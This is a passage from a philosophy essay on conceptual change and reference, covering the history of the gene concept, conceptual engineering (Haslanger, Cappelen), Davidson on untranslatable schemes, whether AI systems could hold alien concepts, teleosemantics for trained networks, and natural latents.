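On this account, Kuhn noticed a mismatch between reference potentials. This mismatch needn't stop anyone from comparing theories, since later scientists can say what their predecessors were referring to in each use of a term. A term's reference potential can also change gradually until none of the original ways of fixing its reference remain.

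Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, discusses the objection that present-day interpreters, not the scientists of the time, select the beliefs that supposedly fix reference. Priestley never sorted his own remarks into those about oxygen and those about nothing. Kitcher can reply that Priestley did intend to describe the gas in front of him. But an interpreter who already knows about oxygen will easily see that intention in whichever remarks turned out to be true. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test for physics that doesn't depend on hindsight. The test is whether one can specify a term's supposed referent within the range of conditions in which the theory is empirically accurate.

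Brigandt argues that even if Kitcher has interpreted every use of "gene" correctly, he has only described how the word's meaning changed, without explaining why the changes were rational.

### Brigandt's three components

Brigandt thinks that the content of a scientific concept has three components:

- its *reference*;
- its *inferential role*, in which he includes only the inferences and explanations that account for its successful use; and
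- its *epistemic goal*, which consists of the kinds of inference, explanation or discovery that the scientific community uses the concept to achieve.

The inferential role is what scientists can do with the concept now, and the goal is what they are trying to do with it. In 1915 a biologist could want to predict how traits pass from parents to offspring and still have a concept of the gene that was poorly suited to making those predictions.

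This gives Brigandt a rule for judging changes of meaning. A change in inferential role is rational if the new role meets the concept's goal better than the old one did. A change in reference is rational if it results from a rational change in inferential role. New evidence alone does not justify a new definition, since biologists learn something about genes every day and seldom redefine the word.

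The rule requires some way to tell which beliefs about genes are part of the concept and which are just beliefs about genes. Nothing seems to decide this. Papineau (1996) says the same of theoretical definitions in general in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, but he argues that this normally does no harm because it seldom makes reference indeterminate. Brigandt doesn't try to draw an exact line either. He includes in the concept whatever explains how scientists succeed in using it, even if some users don't know it.

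### From the classical to the molecular gene

The goal of using the classical concept of a gene was to predict patterns of inheritance. Suppose we cross two pea plants that each carry one version of a gene for round seeds and one for wrinkled seeds. The round version is dominant, so a single copy is enough to produce round seeds. Each parent passes on either version with a probability of 1/2. The probability that an offspring gets two copies of the wrinkled version is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and about three-quarters of the offspring will have round seeds. Classical geneticists could predict this without knowing what genes are made of. They disagreed about that question, and most of their guesses were wrong.

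Classical geneticists could explain why two otherwise identical flies had different eyes by pointing to a difference in one gene, but they couldn't explain how the gene produced its effect. In the 1940s, experiments on microorganisms suggested that each gene directs the production of one enzyme. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Seymour Benzer's research on viruses then showed that mutations and exchanges of genetic material can occur inside a gene. By the 1970s biologists generally thought of a gene as a continuous stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, which it then uses to build a single protein chain.

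The goal had also changed. Molecular biologists used the concept to explain how genes make their products, and no longer mainly to predict inheritance.

| | Classical gene, 1920s and 1930s | Molecular gene, 1960s and 1970s | "Gene" in recent molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Predicting patterns of inheritance | Explaining how genes make their molecular products | The same as in the 1970s |
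| Inferential role | Rules for how genes pass to offspring and affect traits | A structure in DNA and how cells use it | Several structural definitions, depending on the research |
| Reference | Pieces of chromosome that make a difference to traits | Stretches of DNA that code for a product | Varies somewhat with context |

Most genes in the classical sense are also genes in the molecular sense, but not all. Classical geneticists distinguish genes by their effects on an organism's traits, and molecular biologists by the products they code for. In complicated regions of DNA, the two methods can pick out different pieces. The reference of "gene" therefore changed, and at first geneticists mostly didn't notice. Brigandt nevertheless counts the change as progress, because biologists could now explain things they couldn't before. Population geneticists still use the classical concept.

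Because the goal changed as well, Brigandt can't compare the gene concept of 1930 with that of 1975 by a single standard. Judging the earlier changes by the goal of 1975 would beg the question, since nobody had that goal yet. He therefore divides the history into short steps and judges each step by the goal scientists had immediately before it.

Classical geneticists thought of genes partly as units of function, each making its own contribution to the organism. They learned more about that contribution from the discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, so by their own standards they had reason to build those discoveries into the concept. Geneticists then began to concentrate on function and largely stopped trying to explain inheritance. The later discoveries about DNA improved the concept again by this new standard.

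A weakness of the step-by-step test is that it judges changes in inferential role but takes each change of goal as given. A series of steps could therefore pass the test even if the final concept met the original goal worse than the first one did. Brigandt partly deals with this by giving reasons for the change of goal in the case of the gene concept. Geneticists already had an adequate account of inheritance, and understanding how cells and organisms develop required knowing what genes do. These are good reasons, but they come from the wider aims of biology and not from the concept's own goal, so in such cases Brigandt needs something like Queloz's appeal to people's wider concerns.

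### What biologists mean by "gene" today

After the 1970s, biologists found that in many cells, stretches of DNA and their products don't correspond one to one. A cell may copy a stretch with three coding segments, A, B and C, and then join A to B in one case and A to C in another, producing two different proteins. Biologists can call this one gene with two products, or two genes in the same place. When a cell makes one protein from several separate stretches of DNA, they can likewise count those stretches as one gene or several.

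Brigandt thinks it was rational to give up the simple definition, because the goal was to explain how DNA gives rise to products, and biologists had discovered that it does so in more than one way. He also thinks biologists are right not to agree on a new definition. A cell copies a stretch of DNA into the same initial RNA each time, even when it then makes different proteins from that RNA. Biologists who study RNA will therefore often count genes differently from those who study proteins, and each way of counting suits the research it is used for.

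Some biologists and philosophers have suggested abandoning the word "gene", since more exact terms are available for particular structures. Brigandt replies that biologists also need to communicate across specialities, and a general word helps them do so. Usually the context makes clear which kind of gene someone means. When it doesn't, listeners can still roughly understand the speaker, because the categories overlap and biologists share the goal of explaining how DNA makes its products.

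### Whether goals can explain too much

A historian who already knows how a concept changed could pick whichever goal the new version meets better. Every change of meaning would then count as rational, and nothing could count as evidence against the account. Brigandt is open to this suspicion because he says that, at least in biology, we can explain how central concepts changed by assigning goals to them. The suspicion is similar to the complaint that Kitcher chooses in retrospect what fixed reference.

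The historian can reduce this risk by identifying the goal from evidence that predates the change. In the 1920s, geneticists published predicted ratios of offspring and treated departures from them as problems to solve. A historian can tell from this, without knowing about DNA, that they wanted to predict inheritance. Historians can also test a proposed goal against later changes in the definition. If biologists use "gene" to explain how DNA makes products, then discoveries about how this happens should lead them to reconsider the definition, and unrelated discoveries should not. Brigandt's history fits this pattern. If biologists had repeatedly redefined the word in response to unrelated discoveries, he would have been wrong about the goal.

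Some changes also fail the test. In 1948 the Soviet government endorsed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the gene as geneticists understood it, and forced Soviet biologists to abandon genetics. Abandoning it didn't help them predict inheritance or explain anything about cells. It may have served political goals, but only epistemic goals count under Brigandt's rule.

It is harder for the historian to settle how broadly to describe a goal. If classical geneticists wanted to predict patterns of inheritance, the goal of the gene concept had changed by 1970, but if they wanted to understand heredity, it had not. Both descriptions fit much of what they wrote. The choice makes little difference here, because the change seems rational either way. It matters much more for *planet*, because the IAU's definition may be an improvement if the concept's goal is to explain how orbits arise, but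 not if its goal is to explain the structure of worlds. In a note, Brigandt says that when different disciplines use a term for different purposes, each may insist that its own purpose is the real one. That fairly describes the dispute about Pluto, but his rule doesn't settle it.

### Strawson's objection to Carnap

Geneticists changed their concept while trying to describe what they had found, but Carnap wanted philosophers to replace concepts deliberately, through a method he called explication. In an essay published in 1963, Peter Strawson argued that this can't solve a philosophical problem, because people with such a problem are puzzled by concepts they already use. He compared offering them a scientific replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart.

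His objection has much the same form as Kuhn's challenge. When people counted whales as fish, they could truly say "Some fish suckle their young." A zoologist who uses Carnap's concept *piscis* can truly say "No piscis suckles its young." The zoologist hasn't corrected the earlier speaker or answered a question about fish in the older sense.

Carnap replied that a natural language is like a crude pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that special tools do particular jobs better. This explains why someone might want a new concept, but Strawson was asking for help with the old one. Whether a replacement helps depends on the problem. Carnap's two concepts of confirmation removed a paradox that had puzzled philosophers. By contrast, suppose someone worries that nobody deserves punishment if every action has causes outside the agent's control. Defining a "free" action as one that nobody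 physically prevents or compels would yield an exact concept but would not address the worry.

### Haslanger on gender and race

Sally Haslanger's definitions of gender and race, which she proposed in 2000, are among the most discussed deliberate revisions outside science. She asked which concepts would best help people to understand and oppose injustice. Put roughly, someone is a *woman* in her sense if

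- other people systematically subordinate her, whether economically, politically, legally or socially, and
- they mark her out for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

Her definition of a man is similar, with privilege in place of subordination. She gives a parallel account of race, on which a group is *racialised* if its members have a subordinate or privileged social position and people mark them out for that position by bodily features they associate with ancestry from a particular part of the world.

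On these definitions, a queen whom nobody subordinates is not a woman. If the sexes were fully equal, there would be no women left. Haslanger accepts this, and thinks feminists should aim for a world without women in her sense.

Some critics share Haslanger's aims but doubt that her definition serves them. In 2016 Katharine Jenkins objected that it excludes trans women whom other people don't perceive as female, and that feminists should include them. Haslanger could answer such an objection by improving the definition, but that wouldn't answer the charge that she has changed the subject. Someone who wanted to know what it is to be a woman may feel that she has told them about a form of subordination instead.

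Haslanger has given two replies to this. In 2000 she suggested that a revision is acceptable if a term's central functions stay the same, for instance if the new concept still helps explain the main phenomena that people used the old one to describe. In later work she drew on Putnam's account of "water". People referred to H₂O before they knew any chemistry, and in the same way they may have been referring to a social position when they thought they were referring to something biological. If so, her definition states a discovery about what they were already referring to and leaves the reference unchanged.

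The second reply faces the problem that a sample of water is also a sample of liquid, so examples alone don't determine which kind a word names. Similarly, the people speakers call "women" mostly share a social position, but they mostly share biological features too. If the word names whichever kind best explains what these people have in common, then which kind it names depends on whether we want to explain their wages or their risk of ovarian cancer, which brings back the question of purpose.

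### Whether sameness of function preserves the subject

Haslanger's first reply has become popular among philosophers who defend conceptual engineering. In 2018 Michael Prinzing argued that conceptual engineers should aim to preserve a concept's function, and that if they do, they can change its extension without changing the subject. The shared goal that Brigandt describes plays a similar part for "gene", since it gives biologists a reason to treat colleagues who define it differently as studying the same thing.

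Jared Riggs challenged this use of functions in *Deflating the functional turn in conceptual engineering* (2021). One difficulty is that different concepts can have the same function. Suppose that in some wood all the mushrooms with white gills are poisonous and all the others are safe. Foragers there will be equally safe using the concept *poisonous* or the concept *white-gilled*. But asking whether a mushroom is poisonous is different from asking whether its gills are white, so replacing the first concept with the second would change the subject even though the function stayed the same.

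Another difficulty is that one concept can have several functions. The concept of knowledge may help people find good informants, decide when to stop inquiring and judge whom to blame. Suppose a philosopher revises it so that it becomes better for finding informants but worse for judging blame. Sameness of function doesn't tell us whether the revised concept is still about knowledge, because one function has stayed and another has partly gone. If only the central function matters, we need a reason to call one of them central.

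Describing functions more narrowly would help with the mushrooms. We might say that the function of *poisonous* is to track which things would harm people who eat them, and that *white-gilled* does this only by a local accident. But the more narrowly we describe a function, the closer we come to saying that the function of *poisonous* is to pick out poisonous things. Once we say that, function no longer explains why the subject is the same, because we have used the subject to specify the function.

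A more modest claim survives these objections. People have good reason to say that a revised concept doesn't answer their question if it serves none of the purposes for which they used the old one. But they lose little by treating it as a successor when it serves most of those purposes and they can still draw most of the same inferences. Continuity is then a matter of degree, much like similarity in Carnap's criterion. A physicist who knows that Newton's "mass" served two purposes, and which modern quantity serves each, doesn't need to decide whether Einstein changed the subject.

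### Cappelen on topics and control

Herman Cappelen rejects the appeal to functions. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that continuity of *topic* matters instead, and that people can keep talking about the same topic while a word's extension changes. His evidence comes from how people report what others say. Suppose someone said in 1950 that marriage makes people happy. Many countries have since allowed same-sex couples to marry. We can still report that this person thought marriage makes people happy, and someone who denies it today seems to disagree with that person. If sharing a topic required exactly the same extension, such reports would be wrong.

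Cappelen's view explains why the 2006 vote didn't feel like a change of subject. An astronomer who said in 1990 that Pluto is a planet and one who says today that it isn't were both talking about whether Pluto is a planet, and we report them in those words. But such reports are fairly weak evidence that the topic is the same. A teacher may say that Newton thought mass doesn't depend on speed, and students will understand, but the report doesn't settle whether Newton disagreed with a modern physicist who says the same thing but means proper mass by "mass". Cappelen also gives no general rule for where a topic ends. He thinks people may have to dispute this case by case, so his view gives Haslanger and her critics little help in deciding whether she has changed the subject.

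Cappelen also doubts whether anyone can revise meanings on purpose. If reference depends on the history of a word, on experts and on the speakers' surroundings, no individual controls it. A well-known example from Gareth Evans shows how little intentions may count. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. According to Evans, Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. He meant to follow the existing use, yet the name now refers to the island. People also can't steer a process they don't understand, and Cappelen thinks the causes of changes in meaning are too complicated and unsystematic for anyone to understand well. He concludes that people should expect little control over the result when they try to improve their language, not that they should stop trying.

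His doubt is stronger for some words than for others. When the IAU voted on the definition of "planet", most textbooks followed within a few years. Metzger and colleagues still use the word differently, but the IAU's members deliberately changed the dominant scientific use. Legislatures do something similar when they define "adult" for a particular law. Steffen Koch argues that even without such an authority, people may collectively control meanings in the long run. If enough speakers keep using a word in a new way, the facts that fix its reference will eventually change. This seems right, although a single philosopher who proposes a new definition of "woman" or "knowledge" is in a much weaker position than a committee of astronomers.

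Cappelen's doubt also concerns words more than concepts. A jeweller can learn to classify stones as grue by following its definition, whatever the rest of the community does. Similarly, someone who finds Haslanger's concept useful can use it in their own thinking and explain it to others, perhaps under a different name. That may be enough for a sociologist studying subordination. But some concepts are useful only when many people share them. For example, a demanding concept of animal welfare will do little to improve hens' lives if only one inspector uses it.

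## Whether artificial agents could have concepts that humans cannot express

A jeweller can adopt *grue* by following its definition, which uses words the jeweller already understands. Other agents might have concepts that are harder for us to adopt. On Queloz's account, which concepts people need depends on their concerns, capacities and circumstances, so agents who differ from us in these ways should need different concepts. For example, male and female blue tits look much alike to us, but their crown feathers differ in ultraviolet light, which the birds can see. An intelligent blue tit would have a use for colour concepts that we have never needed.

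### Three grades of unfamiliar concept

A concept that no human has yet could be more or less remote from us:

- *We could define it.* Nobody used "gricular" before Hirsch, but anyone who knows "green" and "circular" can understand it at once.
- *We could learn it only from examples.* Nobody teaches a sighted child the word "red" by definition. The child sees red things and learns to apply the word to new ones.
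- *We could not acquire it.* People blind from birth can learn a great deal about red, but they can't learn to recognise it by sight. We are in the same position with the blue tit's colours.

Limited memory could also keep people from learning a concept. Suppose an artificial system sorts patients by thirty yes-or-no features, and no simple pattern determines which combinations it groups together. There are about a billion (2³⁰) combinations. Someone could in principle define the system's concept by listing the combinations it covers, but checking all billion at one a second would take 34 years. A doctor could look up each patient on a computer but could never learn to sort them unaided.

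### Davidson on untranslatable languages

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that we can't make sense of a wholly alien set of concepts. He assumed that languages share a *conceptual scheme*, or system of concepts, if we can translate them into one another. A radically different scheme would then require a language that we couldn't translate. Davidson believed that any evidence that we can't translate some noises is equally evidence that they aren't speech, but he thought this claim needed an argument.

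Davidson asked what could make something a language, other than our being able to translate it. One suggestion is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and to say that another language arranges things differently, we have to pick out those things with concepts we share with its speakers. Another suggestion is that a language fits the evidence. Davidson thought that fitting all possible evidence is the same as being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doubted that we understand truth apart from translation. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he held that a theory of truth for German must imply statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which give a sentence's truth condition by translating it.

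Davidson also considered languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. The friend probably uses "yawl" differently from us, rather than being mistaken about the mast. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of *charity*. Davidson thought that when some disagreement remains, no evidence can force us to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. He didn't conclude that everyone shares one conceptual scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes differing, we can't make sense of their being the same.

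Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a machine with a few strange concepts among many familiar ones. He accepted that one language may have a predicate that matches nothing in another, as long as we can translate enough of the rest to see where the two languages differ.

Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) replies that people can understand a language without translating it. Children learn their first language with nothing to translate it into, and adults can learn another by living among its speakers. He adds that people recognise codes before they break them, and fragments of dead languages before they can read them. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes a different step, the inference that if no languages are untranslatable, there are no alternative schemes.

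Sankey's examples support the possibility of concepts that we could learn only from examples. They give less support to the possibility of concepts that we could never acquire, because a learner who succeeds has acquired the foreign concepts, and whoever wrote an undeciphered inscription probably had needs much like ours. Sankey also argues that we can know what it is for a language to classify things without being able to tell whether certain noises do so. This does apply to concepts we could never acquire, and it counts against Davidson's inference that the idea of an untranslatable language is empty because we would have no test for one. Thomas Nagel made a related point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People with a permanent mental age of nine can't understand Gödel's theorem, and if everyone were like that, the theorem would still be true. Other thinkers may understand things that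 are as far beyond us as the theorem is beyond them. That seems possible, though it doesn't help us tell whether a particular machine has such concepts.

### Cappelen and Dever's examples

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask whether AI systems could have concepts that humans cannot express. They use "content" for what an output or internal state means. Some systems need familiar contents to do their jobs. A hospital, for example, wants a diagnostic system's output to mean that a tumour is malignant. Systems with other jobs might have contents that we lack.

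In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Investigators give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and traffic records. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a disease that nobody had noticed, which we could name, but it could also fit none of our categories. The investigators would at least know that the system was sorting things into those that have the factor and those that don't, so they might learn to recognise it from examples.

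Their other example is a map-making system that can redesign its own methods. It might begin with maps we can read, then adopt stranger projections and mix spatial, temporal and political relations in one arrangement of symbols. Eventually nobody might be able to read the maps. Examples would help less here, because the maps need not contain anything that works like a name or a predicate.

Cappelen and Dever don't think that English output guarantees English content. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", we still need a reason to think it means that Lucie is high risk. They suggest that the English sentences produced by GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, could have expressed constraints on probabilities and had no truth conditions. They present this as a possibility and give no evidence for it.

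Quine and Davidson described a method, *radical translation*, for interpreting an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour and surroundings. Cappelen and Dever think it might yield nothing for an AI system. We might see that the system was classifying things but find that none of our categories matched its own. The method also relies on finding beliefs, desires or rational actions, and the system may have none. That worry applies more to GPT-3 than to later systems, which carry out long tasks with software tools and so give an interpreter more behaviour to work with. Davidson could also ask why we should credit something with contents if it has no beliefs or desires.

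### Bridging and integration

If we can't translate a system's outputs, we might still find contents of our own that correspond to them well enough. Cappelen and Dever call this *bridging*. Sometimes a similar content will do, or one that captures part of the original, as a verbal description captures part of a painting. In other cases we can look for a content that plays a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, but someone who hears it as "I am in pain" will understand most of what matters.

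They apply this to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that no robot may injure a human being. A system without our concept of injury couldn't follow the rule as we state it. Its designers could look among its own concepts for one that depends on facts about human flourishing. A rough match may be enough for conversation but dangerous in a rule, because the system would follow its own concept wherever that differed from ours.

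The alternative is *integration*, in which we acquire the system's contents ourselves. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light when it detects its factor. We could introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy but gives us only an indirect description. Someone who knows no Greek could similarly stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means. Or we could try to make "gloobish" mean the feature itself, with the system only helping to fix which feature that is. That would give us the system's content, but it's unclear how to do it. Deferring to a human expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, and a machine may not have knowledge of that kind.

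### Alien metasemantics

To know whether we have acquired a system's contents, we need to know what determines them. Speakers' intentions, social conventions or causal history might give human words their content. A system has an *alien metasemantics* if something quite different gives its outputs their content. For instance, the meaning of GPT-3's sentences might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. A system with an alien metasemantics need not have alien contents, because an unfamiliar mechanism could produce familiar meanings.

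Not just anything can give something content. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, on the grounds that rocks get their content from where their quartz crystals are. They explain what is wrong with this by appealing to what content is for. They suggest that a name's causal history fixes its reference because people use names to pass on information about distant things they know imperfectly, and names do this better when their reference is fixed that way. The rock's crystals serve no such purpose. But an AI system that guides an economy might have contents that are probability distributions over strategies in certain games, if attributing these to it made the best sense of how well it does its job.

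Usefulness here helps explain why one theory of content applies to a system and another doesn't. If even the purposes of content differ between humans and a machine, Cappelen and Dever would ask what explains those purposes, and so on without limit. Eklund objects in *AI and Alien Languages* that this makes the meaning of any word depend on an endless series of further facts. He prefers one general theory of what gives things content, with more specific theories for humans and machines. This is simpler, and Cappelen and Dever could accept it without giving up their examples.

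### Eklund on alien languages

Eklund distinguishes three ways a language could be strange. It could have predicates like "grue", perhaps so complicated that we could never learn them. It could build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates nor anything else we recognise. Or it could describe the world without sentences that have truth conditions. He doesn't count the language with strange predicates as alien, because it has the same structure as ours. So in his sense, a concept we could never acquire need not be alien, and we might in principle learn an alien language.

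Clear examples of alien languages are hard to find. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund discusses a language invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, which has no nouns and uses a verb, "to moon", where we would speak of the moon. This is odd, but not clearly alien, since our languages have verbs too. A language could also consist entirely of names, so that "Socrates Plato" was a complete sentence. But if putting two names together meant that they named the same person, the sentence would be an ordinary identity statement in an unusual form. Eklund still thinks alien languages are possible, because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

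Eklund connects them with AI because language models learn through general methods. Noam Chomsky and his followers hold that humans learn language with the help of an innate structure specific to language. If they are right, a model's sentences might look like English but have a different structure, or no linguistic structure at all. Eklund calls this speculation and admits that a general learner could acquire English with its actual structure. He thinks the case is better for a language that AI systems developed for themselves, since we would have no reason to expect it to have a human structure.

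### Introducing a word for an alien term

Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that no language is alien in Eklund's sense. Suppose angels speak an alien language with the term "flurg". We can say, "Let *F* refer to whatever the angels refer to with 'flurg', if it refers at all," and our language then has a word for the same thing.

Eklund had anticipated this and replied that *F* would refer to the thing without presenting it in the way the angels' term does. "Socrates is wise" displays an object and a property, but a single letter "A" with the same meaning would not. *How to Speak an Alien Language* answers that even "A" could display them, if we let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise. In the same way, we could stipulate that *F* has whatever structure "flurg" has. Richardson grants that such stipulations may be impossible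 in practice but sees no reason they would be impossible in principle.

This stipulation probably doesn't achieve much, since we wouldn't know which parts of *F* stood for what. Richardson accepts that we would still lack a kind of understanding. We could know that "flurg" means a certain thing without being able to think the thought that an angel has on hearing it. Richardson defines a language as alien if understanding it in this direct way takes mental resources that human languages don't require, or uses familiar ones in a fundamentally different way.

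Having a word for something is not enough to have the concept, though, because a concept also has to be useful for recognising things and drawing inferences about them. Someone who has only the word *F* can't recognise a flurg or infer anything from its presence, except by asking an angel. So humans may be able to refer to anything an artificial agent thinks about and still lack some of its concepts.

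### What training selects for

All of this assumes that an AI system's states have some content. In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever try to explain how they could, using theories that philosophers developed for humans. Teleosemantics derives a state's content from what selection favoured it for, so it may seem unable to give a language model's states any content, because language models didn't evolve. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this problem for theories that rely solely on evolutionary history. It also discusses Swampman, Davidson's imaginary creature, an exact physical copy of a person that forms by chance. Swampman has no history of selection, so on these theories his thoughts are about nothing, which many people find hard to accept.

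A trained network has a relevant history. It starts with more or less arbitrary numerical settings. The training program scores the network's output for error, changes each setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback, along with natural selection, among the processes that can preserve a way of behaving and so set a standard of success for it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether training can do this for language models.

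What a state represents should then depend on what training rewarded. Engineers might train a network to match the judgements of human credit assessors who distrust market traders, even though the traders repay their loans. When the network labels a trader "high risk", the output is false if it means that the trader will probably default, but true if it means that the assessors would consider the trader a bad risk. Training rewarded agreement with the assessors, which favours the second reading. Training on repayment records would have favoured the first. This resembles the dispute over whether a frog's signal means "food" or "small dark moving thing", except that here engineers can change what is selected for.

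Most language models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Suppose 70% of sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest if the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even though Sydney is not the capital. At this stage, training rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers, which favours true answers where the raters can recognise them.

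The model's states could still represent more than words. If a state improved the model's predictions because it tracked which cities are capitals, teleosemantics could count it as representing that. What a state represents depends on how it helped prediction, which we can't tell from the training rule alone.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a further difficulty. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but as an account of how representation first arises, it assumes the kind of organisation it was supposed to explain. A network early in training may be an example, since there may be no fact yet about what its states are for. A defender of teleosemantics could accept this and say that content appears gradually, with no first moment.

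### Whether language models inherit reference

On the causal-historical view, people inherit the reference of a name from earlier speakers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that language models may inherit it in much the same way from the people who wrote their training text, in which case "Canberra" means Canberra when a model prints it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists this argument among the main replies to scepticism about meaning in models. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill offer another reply, that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Ellie Pavlick thinks we should settle the matter by studying models' internal representations. In a 2022 survey, researchers in natural language processing split about evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial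 sense.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's words can have meaning even if the model has no thoughts, because those words depend on a language that already exists. He applies Gareth Evans's account of names, on which some people, the *producers* of a naming practice, help sustain the name's connection to its bearer, while others just use the name. On this account, a language model can use "Canberra" meaningfully but can't be a producer. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces how reference could pass from things in the world, through people's dealings with them, to what people write, and then through training to a model's parameters and outputs.

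A causal route of this kind isn't enough, since a parrot that repeats "Canberra" also got the word from people talking about the city. Kripke also required speakers to intend to follow the earlier use, and a model may have no intentions. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that people read text for its meaning, while a model processes numbers that stand for pieces of text. That doesn't settle whether models can refer, because a description of someone's brain cells wouldn't mention meaning either. Models also do much more with "Canberra" than a parrot does, such as answering new questions about the city. Models probably inherit reference if it requires only competent use of a word within an existing practice. If it also requires an intention to follow that practice, the answer depends on whether models have intentions.

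Even if a model's words inherit their reference from us, its internal states may not. Someone can type "gloobish" and mean what everyone else means by it, while relying on private associations to decide when to type it. Similarly, a network could print "high risk" with its ordinary English meaning after sorting applicants by a feature that has no name in any human language. The output would not reveal this unfamiliar concept, so we would have to look for it in the network's internal states.

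## Evidence on whether AI systems form human concepts

When a neural network processes a word or a picture, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *vector*. Researchers can use these vectors to work out which things the network treats as alike, and then compare its groupings with those of other networks and of people.

### What convergence and divergence would show

If the structure of the world largely determines which concepts an intelligent system forms, systems with different designs should form much the same concepts as one another and as people. If goals and training matter more, systems with different goals or training data should form different concepts, even in the same world.

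Language models are a poor test of these predictions. They learn from text written by people who had already sorted the world into birds, furniture and fruit. A model that groups robins with sparrows may be reflecting how people use the words. If everyone still counted whales as fish, a model trained on their writing would probably put whales near cod. Systems that learn without human text, or that have different goals from ours, provide better evidence.

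If AI systems formed the same concepts as humans, that wouldn't by itself count against the usefulness view. On Boyd's account, agents who want to predict the same things in the same world have reason to form the same categories. It would be more surprising if agents with very different goals formed the same concepts. If AI systems didn't form human concepts, that wouldn't refute the joint-carving view either, because that view is about which concepts are better, not which ones a system will form.

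### Natural latents

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has defended the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world itself favours certain ways of summarising its details, and that a wide variety of intelligent systems will learn to use them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another agent's terms, even if it doesn't know what the other agent's concepts are.

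Suppose Alice and Bob both study a container of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two separate portions of the gas. Each agent explains how the portions are related with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the agent infers and doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent variable, Λ, is the temperature. It approximately satisfies two conditions:

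- *Mediation.* Once Alice knows Λ, learning about one portion tells her nothing more about the other: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy.* Alice could work out Λ from either portion alone: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂), for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*. In their main theorem, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Alice can then guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

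Redundancy is enough because Bob's variable must contain everything the two portions have in common. Otherwise, he could still learn something about one portion from the other. Either portion reveals the temperature, so they have it in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the full state of the first portion as his variable. Alice's variable would then be a function of Bob's only if the first portion determined it. The same argument applies to the second portion.

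A coin of unknown bias shows how the theorem works when its conditions hold only roughly. Carol thinks every bias is equally likely and flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias satisfies mediation because, for someone who knows it, seeing one batch gives no further information about the other. The majority result, heads or tails, approximately satisfies redundancy because it will be the same in both batches unless the coin is nearly fair. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with about 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. An agent who thinks in terms of bias can therefore understand one who thinks only about whether a coin lands mostly heads. The reverse doesn't hold, since "mostly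 heads" doesn't distinguish a bias of 60% from one of 90%.

The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, which excludes some of the most interesting disagreements. For example, it doesn't apply to two jewellers if one generalises with *green* and the other with *grue*. It also can't explain why agents would come to make the same predictions.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but Bob may still have no convenient concept for it. Speakers of Gricular, for example, have all the information they need to pick out green things but no single word for them. There may also be no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts of the world share some quantity and are otherwise independent. Temperature comes close to being one, but Wentworth and Lorell don't show that *tree* or *promise* does.

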